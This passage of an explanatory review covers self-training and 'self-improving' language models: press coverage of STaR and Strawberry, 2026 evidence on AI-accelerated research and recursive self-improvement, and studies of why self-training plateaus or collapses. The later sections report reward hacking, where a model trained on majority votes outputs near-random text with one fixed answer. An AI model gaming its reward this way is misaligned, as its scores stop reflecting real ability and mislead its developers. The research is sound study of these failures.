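In July 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) described Strawberry, a secret OpenAI project earlier known as Q*, which was meant to let models plan ahead and do research on the web by themselves. An unnamed source told Reuters that Strawberry had similarities to STaR. Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor and one of STaR's creators, said that STaR lets models raise their own intelligence by repeatedly creating their own training data. He said it could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, which he called "both exciting and terrifying".

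The Reuters reporting does not establish that OpenAI had a self-improving system that might soon outstrip people. The internal document that Reuters saw described what Strawberry was supposed to achieve but not how. The claim that Strawberry resembled STaR came from one person. Goodman was talking about STaR in principle, and Reuters stated that he had no connection with OpenAI and was not familiar with Strawberry.

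The coverage kept the hedges about sourcing but omitted that STaR used human-supplied answers to choose which data to keep. Reuters described a model that creates its own training data, which is true of STaR, but didn't mention those answers or that GPT-J still failed most grade-school word problems after this training. "Transcend human-level intelligence" was a statement about where such a method might lead with far better models, and the 2022 experiments offered no direct evidence for it.

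The source may well have been right about the resemblance to STaR, since OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was also trained on reasoning it had written. In that loose sense, STaR was a precursor to many later systems.

### Questions the model asked itself

Absolute Zero appeared in 2025, and Wired covered it in January 2026 under the headline *AI Models Are Starting To Learn By Asking Themselves Questions*. Wired suggested that "perhaps" AI can learn in a more human way, by thinking up interesting questions and trying to answer them. It said the system showed that AI can learn to reason this way while playing with code.

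Wired accurately reported the important detail that the system checks its work by running the code, which told readers that the model was not grading its own answers. The phrase "learn to reason" is more doubtful, because the strongest base models could already reason fairly well.

The emphasis on interesting questions also fits the evidence poorly, since most of the gain remained when Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained.

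MIT researchers titled their paper on SEAL *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a more modest term than "self-improving" and one that fits what they measured. "Adapting" could still suggest that the model keeps accumulating knowledge, but SEAL gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

### Was the wording fair?

There is a reasonable case for calling these results self-improvement. The models' weights changed, and their scores rose, often on questions left out of training. They also needed fewer human labels. STaR needed an answer key, PaLM improved without one, and Absolute Zero used no human-written questions in its reinforcement learning. People also use the word "self" loosely. We call a student who works through a textbook alone self-taught, even though someone else wrote the exercises and answers.

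Wong argued that the work matters even if it never leads to superintelligence, because human evaluators are slow, inconsistent and expensive, and a model that could stand in for them would be worth a great deal to the companies.

Since Good's 1965 essay, "self-improving AI" had suggested a machine that gets better at making itself better, and many readers would have understood the headlines that way. But in these experiments, even SEAL, people had fixed the update procedure in advance. The word "self" also obscures the role of answer keys, separate reward models and Python. "Improving" suggests an ongoing process, although people had run only a few rounds.

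"Trained on its own filtered outputs" would have been an accurate but much duller description of most of the papers. Reporters covered the papers rather well. They were good at spotting weak benchmarks and thin sources, but they tended to leave out the number of training rounds and the outside help, which distinguished the experiments from the older idea of self-improving AI.

### What the phrase refers to in late 2026

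By early 2026, some headlines about self-improving AI were about something other than models trained on their own outputs. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) drew on a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The headline could have described any paper in the previous sections, but the report was about AI companies using AI in their own research, and how little reliable information policymakers had on this practice.

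In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", but not yet "self-improving AI". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes the passage.

Suppose an AI system at a laboratory tests fifty changes to the training code and finds one that gives the same result with a tenth less computation. The system's own weights don't change, but the next model benefits, even though it may never train on anything the first one wrote. Self-training methods such as STaR and the self-rewarding loop instead change the model's weights and keep the training code fixed. The newer process becomes recursive if the next model is better at finding such changes, and if that advantage outweighs the growing difficulty of finding them.

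METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied whether this is happening. In one of its 2026 *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether AI's help with research could feed back strongly enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. In another, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done. Research output need not have risen as much as code output.

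In November 2026 METR published a longer assessment of Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice (1.3 to 3 times) their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work on AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. This is a direct claim about the feedback that Good described.

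#### The pretraining-loss data

Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Pachocki reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

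OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that had been kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

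The calculation uses only dates and losses. It can show that progress sped up but not what caused it, so the factor of seven does not measure AI's contribution. More computing power, better data, human ideas and AI-written code could all have produced the same speedup. METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, did try to estimate AI's share.

Within days, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a rival explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, close to the bend in the line, in similar terms. gw called this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming to know that it was correct.

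The earlier part of the curve fits this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz pointed out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Any recovery looks dramatic compared with a period in which pretraining had nearly stalled. Mowshowitz also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

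Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the kind of training that this debate began with. Models improved enormously while the loss curve was flat, and Mowshowitz credits almost all of that improvement to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, as in STaR. Methods descended from the self-training papers therefore contributed a great deal to progress during the flat period. Many now read the sudden drop in loss in 2026 as a sign of recursive self-improvement, but it came from pretraining, the part of training that draws least on those methods.

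Both companies want to use the measurements to control the pace. Pachocki proposed limits on loss that laboratories would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan thought loss was useful for research but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that a laboratory held back on pretraining would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning.

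Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that a burst of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, "could conceivably" come as soon as 2027. Two weeks later, Lorica dropped "conceivably" and reported that Pachocki "thinks we could see" such a burst.

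## Why do the gains stop after a few rounds?

Most of the loops described so far soon levelled off. ReST-EM made most of its gain on MATH in the first round, R-Zero's later rounds added little, and the self-rewarding model had almost stopped improving by its fourth round. Much of the later work on this problem builds on an explanation from Song and colleagues. They measured how much a model's own judgments of its answers could still improve them, then trained the model and measured again.

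### The generation-verification gap

Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a model f writes. For questions with one right answer, this is just its accuracy. A verifier g scores the answers, and a program reweights them by score, for example by discarding everything below a cut-off. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f).

When a model judges its own work, f and g are the same model.

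Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 60 times. When it checks these answers, it accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 54 are right, so filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 73%, and the gap is 13 points. A model that learned to write exactly like those 74 answers would be right 73% of the time.

In the second round, this new model writes only the kinds of answer that the verifier accepts, so if the verdicts haven't changed, the filter removes nothing. The gap is zero, although more than a quarter of the answers are still wrong.

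The loop stops this abruptly only if the verifier repeats its mistakes. If each verdict were independent, with a 90% chance of accepting a right answer and a 50% chance of accepting a wrong one, a second pass would raise accuracy to 83% and a third to 90%. Song and colleagues found some evidence that real verifiers tend to repeat their verdicts. When they had Qwen-1.5 models judge the same answers 64 times each, the bigger models gave most answers nearly the same verdict every time.

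The gap is hard to compare between models because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. The relative gap divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement, then averages the results over all questions. In the example it is 13/40, or about a third.

A round of self-training needs varied answers, since a filter can't choose among identical ones. It also needs a verifier whose scores say something about quality, which is what the gap measures. Finally, the updated model has to reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. If it falls short of their average quality by no more than ε, then

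J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε.

### The gap over several rounds

Song and colleagues ran the self-training loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models. Each model wrote a short justification before judging each of its own answers correct or incorrect, then trained on the answers it had judged correct. They chose models that had only been pretrained because a chat model may already have been through some self-training.

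| Model size | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.2 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 3.6 | 21.8 |

The gaps were small to begin with. Even a perfect update would have added only about 4 points to the 7B model's score, and less to the others.

At every size, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, so the larger models did not keep improving for longer. On the harder MATH benchmark, it took about four rounds. The type of verdict mattered more than the size of the model. When the score was the probability that the 7B model gave to the word "Correct", the gap nearly closed after one round. Scoring this way tended to push accuracy on each question toward 0% or 100% immediately, while written justifications slightly improved accuracy on most questions.

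Part of the first-round improvement came from better formatting rather than from the gap. The 7B and 14B models scored higher after one round than their original accuracy plus the gap, which is the most that perfect imitation of the filtered answers could produce. Before training, a lenient marking script gave the models higher scores than a strict one that accepted an answer only in the required place, but after one round the two scripts gave matching scores. Such a jump makes later rounds look flatter by comparison, so a steep start followed by a plateau does not always mean that a model has used up its ability to judge.

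More worryingly, pass@k rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k. A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. A model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 5% of the time. After training, the figures are 95% and 0%. Its average pass@1 has risen from 32.5% to 47.5%, but its average pass@64 has fallen from about 98% to 50%. In the next round it will write no correct answers to the second question, so there will be none for a filter to select.

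### Plateaus as exponential curves

If the gap drives improvement, progress should slow as the gap shrinks. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into a pair of equations. They measured ability by uncertainty, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is for an answer drawn at random. The verifier's, U_v, is for an answer that the model has picked from several of its own. Lower uncertainty stands for greater ability. With G = U_s − U_v and time t in epochs (passes through the training questions), the equations are

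dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b),

where k and b are constants and α is larger than β, so that the solver improves faster and catches up. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that G decays exponentially. The solver's uncertainty then follows

U_s(t) = U_s(∞) + [U_s(0) − U_s(∞)] × e^(−k(α−β)t),

with a final level of

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − [α/(α−β)] × [G(0) − b/k].

Suppose b = 0 and α is twice β. If the solver starts at 40 and the verifier at 30, the solver falls by 20 and the verifier by 10, so they meet at 20. If the verifier starts at 25 instead, they meet at 10. The final model is therefore better when the verifier starts out better. If b is above zero, the gap settles at b/k instead of closing, and training stalls while the model can still pick answers better than the ones it usually writes.

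Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of self-training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on GSM8K and MATH. The curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation (R² above 0.9). Accuracy on the training questions rose from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K and from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH, although the model never trained on the answer key.

A close fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, though. Most quantities that fall quickly and then level off will fit an exponential whose start, rate and limit are all free, especially over ten epochs. Answer selection also creates part of the gap. Among the answers that the language model scores highly enough, a program chooses the one with the lowest uncertainty per token, so U_v would tend to be lower than U_s even if the scores were worthless. Sun and colleagues call their mathematical model phenomenological, meaning it describes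 the curve without deriving it from how the network learns. It may still be useful for deciding when to stop, since a few early epochs give an estimate of the limit.

The equations also predict that better verdicts from outside should raise the limit, regardless of when they arrive. A test of this replaced some of the chosen answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. On MATH, Phi-4-mini gained 1.2 points on average and Llama-3.2-3B gained 3.4, but on GSM8K, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 and Llama lost 0.8. The timing made little difference in most cases. For Llama on MATH, however, introducing all the outside answers at the start gave a score 2.2 points higher than introducing them in the eighth epoch, which isn't negligible compared with the average gain of 3.4.

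### Trivia, Sudoku and size

Self-training relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one, which isn't true for some tasks. Song and colleagues tested models from three developers on 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions. Filtering never raised accuracy by as much as one point and often lowered it. They say this is because a model needs the same fact to recognise a correct answer as to give one.

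In Sudoku, by contrast, checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in, but most models still gained nothing, even on small 4-by-4 puzzles. Qwen-2 72B gained the most. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this by 17 points. Llama 3.1 70B went from 1.7% to 7.2%, and Qwen-1.5 72B gained about a point. Size alone was not enough, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 70 billion weights got slightly worse. Song and colleagues suspect that models see a lot of mathematical checking in pretraining but very little Sudoku checking, so only the strongest can work out how to do it. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

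On GSM8K, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, provided that the models gave written scores from 1 to 10. For Qwen-2 models it was 1.6% at 0.5 billion weights, 10.0% at 1.5 billion, 13.7% at 7 billion and 14.3% at 72 billion. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. However, the 7B Qwen-1.5 model had a smaller relative gap than the 4B one, and chatbot versions often didn't follow the trend at all. Together with the results over several rounds, the trend suggests that larger models improve more before the gains stop, but don't keep improving for more rounds.

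### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) directly challenge the trivia result in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. After every pass through the training sentences, they tested whether each model could give the answer and whether it could judge an answer someone else proposed.

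The models consistently learned to recognise facts before they could produce them, and in most cases further training closed the gap. It opened again when the researchers trained them on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to produce the old facts faster than the ability to recognise them. A developer watching only the loss on the training text would miss these changes.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. GPT 5.4 gave the right final score half the time for basketball games from around 2013. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Raising its reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often it was right.

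Davidson and colleagues think the earlier study found no gap on trivia because the models had seen those facts often enough for it to close. That is hard to reconcile with the scores, since no model answered more than 46% of the questions correctly. The models could score this low and still show no gap if they knew some facts well and others not at all, but neither study tests for this.

The two studies also set different tasks. Researchers wrote the wrong answers in the experiments with invented facts, whereas a model in self-training generates its own. Those should be harder for it to reject, because it generated them after assigning them a high probability. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model could improve by filtering its own answers, so their work shows that models can judge facts they can't recall, but not that a self-training loop could use this ability.

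When they rewrote the training sentences to replace a fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. In such a loop, a filter based on those judgments would let outdated answers through.

### Losing variety with a perfect answer key

Loops that use an answer key also level off, even though the key never accepts a wrong final answer and so should prevent the kind of stall seen in the 100-answer example. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained three open models on general knowledge, mathematics and code, and marked the models' solutions against the correct answers in each dataset. Accuracy generally rose, then flattened or slipped after four or five rounds. Llama 2 7B, for example, went from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K, but only from 5.9% to 8.1% on MATH.

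While accuracy rose, the models' solutions became less varied and the models got worse at problems unlike those in training. Wu and colleagues call this self-improvement reversal. They also describe the process as free of external signals, but the training depends on an answer key.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss of variety in Mistral 7B's solutions over nine rounds in *B-STaR*. They started from a model fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with the MATH dataset, and in each round it wrote 32 solutions per question. When solutions were selected only by checking their final answers against the answer key, the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions fell sharply. Some of that fall may be an artifact, because a model that solves more problems writes more correct solutions, and these will repeat one another more often even if it knows as many methods as before.

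Pass@32 doesn't have this problem. The table compares it with pass@1, in percent.

| Training of Mistral 7B | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@32 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied solutions only | 36.6 | 88.5 | 17.0 | 60.8 |
| Self-training with the answer key | 44.0 | 88.1 | 23.0 | 57.2 |
| The same, plus a model that scores each step | 46.8 | 91.4 | 23.2 | 62.6 |
| B-STaR | 53.8 | 93.6 | 27.8 | 67.2 |

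With the answer key alone, pass@1 on MATH rose by 6 points while pass@32 fell by 3.6. On GSM8K, pass@32 hardly changed. The fall on MATH was avoidable, because a version of the loop that went longer between rounds reached 63.4% with the same answer key.

In the mathematics of ReST-EM, removing the wrong solutions leaves the proportions among the right ones unchanged, so it isn't obvious why a perfect filter should reduce variety. Zeng and colleagues suspect that selecting on the final answer alone favours similar lines of reasoning. Chance may also play a part. A method that accounts for 2% of a model's correct solutions has about a 52% chance of being absent from a random sample of 32 of them. When it is absent, the model trains only on the other methods, and the rare one becomes rarer.

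#### Changing the settings as the model changes

Most loops keep the same sampling temperature and the same passing mark throughout. B-STaR resets both before every round, choosing the combination with the best average "balance score" on a small set of training questions. For one question the score is

min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n,

where n is the number of solutions kept, n′ is the number of different correct ones among them, and n* is the number of correct solutions wanted. Suppose the target is 8. Keeping two solutions, both correct, scores only 0.25, because there are too few. Keeping 64 solutions with 16 different correct ones also scores 0.25, because most are wrong. Keeping ten with eight different correct ones scores 0.8.

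The program chose a low temperature of 0.5 in the first round, when the model made many mistakes, and had raised it to 1.1 by the fifth, when the solutions had started to look alike. It also lowered the passing mark slightly. Accuracy kept rising for longer than with fixed settings, and the final scores were higher than with any fixed combination the researchers tried.

B-STaR seems to postpone the plateau more than remove it. Its average balance score rose quickly at first but barely changed over the last three rounds, at 0.673, 0.678 and 0.679. Its advantage over other methods was also smaller with a stronger model. Llama 3.1 8B reached 29.2% on MATH with B-STaR and 28.2% with the best other method.

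### Bad verdicts or too little variety?

Several groups have measured the plateau, the shrinking gap and the fall in pass@k for large k, but the cause is less certain. A potential reason for the plateau, according to Song and colleagues, is that the verifier rejects rare correct answers and accepts common wrong ones, so the model converges on wrong answers and no better ones remain to select.

They tested part of this explanation by changing the verifier. When the solutions of Qwen-1.5 7B on GSM8K were checked against an answer key, pass@k did not fall over the rounds. When the much stronger Qwen-1.5 72B judged them, pass@k fell as before, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers. The loss on GSM8K therefore seems to come from mistaken verdicts rather than repetition. With Mistral and an answer key, pass@32 was also stable on GSM8K, but it dropped on MATH. Solutions to harder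 problems may lose variety even when every verdict on the final answer is right.

None of this proves that the loss of variety stops the gains. B-STaR comes closer to testing this, because it changes the variety directly. Adjusting only the temperature raised the final score from 46.8% to 53.1% on GSM8K, though only from 23.2% to 25.0% on MATH. But temperature affects both how many solutions are correct and how much they differ, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

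*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), from a group mostly at Google, gives the clearest evidence that a model's poor judgments of its own answers can stall self-training. It used logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, wrote solutions, judged each one several times, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. The model trained on puzzles with two or three people and was then tested on puzzles with up to eight.

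The model's accuracy went from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. The last gain is doubtful, because these are the best results from several thresholds for agreement among the model's repeated verdicts, and with other thresholds the third round lowered the score. When the answer key replaced those verdicts in the third round, accuracy rose to 52.6%. The model, the puzzles and the training method were the same, so the model had still been writing solutions it could learn from, but it couldn't identify them reliably enough. Its judgment had improved after the first round of training, but evidently not by enough.

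Better verdicts can sometimes come from the model itself. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking a model for its verdict catch different mistakes. For Qwen-2 1.5B on GSM8K, filtering by the probability of "Correct" gave a gap of 5.3 points, filtering by a written score gave 2.8, and keeping only the answers that passed both filters gave 7.7. In the 100-answer example, a second pass by the same verifier removed nothing, but a different kind of check by the same model might have removed some answers.

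Qi and colleagues had some success with revision. The model judged a solution, received its own verdict as feedback and tried again. The researchers then trained it on cases where it had turned a rejected solution into an accepted one. Revision gives the model new solutions to learn from as well as a choice among the old ones. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost as high as the 53.6% it reached with the answer key. The 4B model reached 42.2%, against 46.6% with the key, and the 1B model did not improve, partly because it often changed solutions that had been right. The 12B result comes from one kind of puzzle and a single round, so it isn't known whether a second round would have added anything.

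## Why does rewarding a model's own confidence help at first and then do harm?

Most of the loops in the previous section levelled off. Methods that reward a model for agreement among its answers or for confidence, such as TTRL and Intuitor, often raise scores about as fast as training with an answer key would. With enough further training, the scores fall again, sometimes to almost nothing.

### Good answers that a model rarely writes

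These rewards help at first, which is odd because a result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that a model can't create new information by training on its own output without outside feedback. Huang, Block and colleagues (a different group from those behind the PaLM experiment and R-Zero) suggested an explanation in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). A model may already give a good answer a higher probability than any other and still seldom write it.

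Suppose a model opens 60% of its solutions with "Add" and 40% with "Multiply". After "Add" there are ten equally likely continuations, so each of those complete solutions has a probability of 6%. After "Multiply" the model continues the same way nine times in ten, so that solution has a probability of 36%. Always picking the most likely next word produces a 6% solution that starts with "Add" and misses the 36% one. Finding the most likely complete response is computationally hard in the worst case, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy.

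Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses with the highest self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. In the simplest version, which most of their proofs use, the score is the log-probability of the whole response under the base model. They call a model sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the base model's most likely response a probability of at least 1 − δ. If that probability is above one half, picking the sharpened model's most likely word at each step is certain to produce that response.

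The number of samples needed depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the average of 1/p* over prompts, where p* is the probability that the base model gives to its most likely response. The coefficient would be about 2.8 if every prompt were like the example, and 10,000 if the most likely response appeared once in 10,000 samples. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only draws responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most likely of many samples comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can require fewer samples, under extra assumptions about the model.

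Coverage here refers to the response to which the model assigns the highest probability, which may be wrong. There is fairly encouraging evidence that it tends to be right. When Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 responses and kept the most probable one, at least one model on every dataset did better than when it chose its response word by word. Training Phi-3.5-Mini on responses selected this way improved its accuracy, at the best point in training, by a relative 19% on MATH and 12% on a logic test, but only 2% on GSM8K.

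Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse. Llama 3.2 3B's probabilities poorly predicted whether its answers were correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's most likely responses were often short and skipped the reasoning.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

He and colleagues worked out what sharpening does when the reward is a vote. Let p be the chance that the model gives the majority answer. Solutions that reach this answer earn a reward of 1, so the exp(reward / β) factor from the first section multiplies their probability by e^(1/β). The others earn 0 and gain nothing. Rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

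p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round multiplies the majority answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1. The table shows the probabilities round by round for a question on which the majority answer starts at 0.40 and a second answer at 0.35, with β = 1 and each round trained to its optimum.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
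| Second answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All other answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The model's accuracy on this question more than doubles if the majority answer is correct, but drops from 35% to 4% if the second answer is correct. Starting accuracy is almost the same in both cases, and the calculation is identical because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

This can still raise average accuracy over a whole set of questions. If the majority answer is right on 60 of 100 questions like this one, and the second answer is right on the other 40, average accuracy starts at 38% and reaches 57% after three rounds. With more rounds, it approaches 60%, the accuracy of the original model's majority vote.

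He and colleagues proved that p converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout and every update makes it more likely. The proof in their appendix uses a slightly stronger version of the second assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. Otherwise the updates could shrink so quickly that p never converged to 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result, with the same warning about what happens when the most likely answer is wrong.

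Real training takes one small step per round, so it progresses more slowly than the table shows. The shortfall, 1 − p, eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round only if every round reaches its optimum. He and colleagues also left out the penalty that β controls in most of their experiments, so the formula describes the direction of those runs better than their speed.

They tested the assumptions by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples in each vote. The majority answers never changed, and their shares rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. The main experiments used only eight samples per vote, which makes the first assumption less reliable. Given the starting probabilities in the table, and assuming the remaining answers are scattered, the second answer would get more votes than the first in about 36% of eight-sample votes.

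### What happened to Qwen3-1.7B

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early on, training with the vote matched or beat training with the answer key on all three tests. Later, the model's answers agreed with the vote increasingly often while its test scores fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the reward goes up without the model getting better at the task.

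They then tried to prevent the collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples per vote and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined everything that had helped, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

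Taking the majority vote over more samples made the model collapse sooner, even though it gives a more accurate estimate of the model's most likely answer. With 32 samples per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps. With 16 it lasted up to 220 steps, and with eight or fewer it completed a full pass through the training data. He et al. think a larger sample strengthens the push towards the majority answer.

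Five versions of the reward failed in three ways:

- **Slow decline.** The vote and Intuitor's self-certainty score lost accuracy gradually and held up through the first pass.
- **Very short answers.** One reward was the probability of the whole response. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response 0.00003, so the model learned to be brief.
- **Repetition.** Two rewards averaged the model's certainty over all the tokens, which removes the advantage of brevity. But a phrase that the model has already repeated several times is very easy to predict, and padding a response with it raises the average.

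To see whether the training was correcting mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, for 100 passes each, using one of the averaged-certainty rewards. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the training increased the model's confidence in its initial top answer.

### One answer for every question

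The arithmetic explains why scores rise, but not why they collapse. If the majority answers stayed fixed, the score in the 100-question example would level off at 60%, well above its starting point. The score can fall a long way only if the majority answers change.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers that matched the majority vote over 32 samples, then tested it on problems from other sources. On two of the three training sets, its best scores essentially matched those from training with the answer key. On the third and hardest, DAPO, the score peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of what answer-key training eventually reached, and then fell. On all three sets, the peak was about double the base model's score.

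After the peak, the reward jumped and the model's output moved sharply away from the original model's. Shafayat and colleagues read the output and found near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This gets the maximum reward without solving anything, because when all 32 samples give the same answer, all 32 match the vote.

Training on every question updates the same weights, so a behavior rewarded on one question can spread to the others. The theorem doesn't account for this because it treats each question separately.

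Errors can also accumulate before any dramatic failure. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, tracked TTRL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that the share of correct individual rewards fell from nearly 95% to about 80%, while the share of questions with a correct majority stayed around 70%. As the model's answers became less varied, fewer samples disagreed with a wrong majority, so TTRL's "lucky hits" became rarer.

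### Small sets of questions are safer

TTRL trained on as few as 30 problems and showed no such collapse. To test whether the number of problems was the reason, He et al. trained on subsets of DAPO-17k ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. The runs with 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. The difference between 32 and 512 held in three repetitions.

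Repetition can't be the cause, because each of the 32 problems came up 600 times, while most of the 16,384 came up only once or twice. He et al. suggest that the model can settle a few dozen problems with small, local changes. Consistent with this, the 32-problem run moved the model only about half as far from its starting point as the 512-problem run.

Shafayat and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's samples soon agreed on nearly every problem. Once all the samples for a problem agree, the model has nothing further to learn from them. A large dataset still has questions on which the samples disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement. Neither group tested its explanation directly, but both explanations fit the result.

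### When wrong votes help

He and colleagues also picked 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps of training, every vote was wrong. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose anyway.

In a smaller version of this test, the model trained on six problems, one at a time, where the most highly rewarded sample was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right, but the same two had also been corrected in the 25-problem experiment, when the model trained on them directly. A little sharpening of almost any kind might have corrected them, so they are weak evidence of how often wrong rewards help elsewhere.

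Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the larger result by looking at the whole batch. In reinforcement learning, each question in a batch contributes a change to the weights, and the update is the sum of these changes. They found that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions. A wrong label therefore has very little influence on its own question. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction across the batch.

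Each question contributes to the model's update. Contributions that share a direction add up in proportion to the number of questions, while unrelated ones partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. Going from 16 questions to 256 makes the shared part 16 times as large and the unrelated part only four times as large. Wilson and colleagues measured both parts in five Qwen and Llama models. They found that the updates the answer key would have produced shared a direction across questions, while the errors from voting were about as unrelated to one another as those from random rewards.

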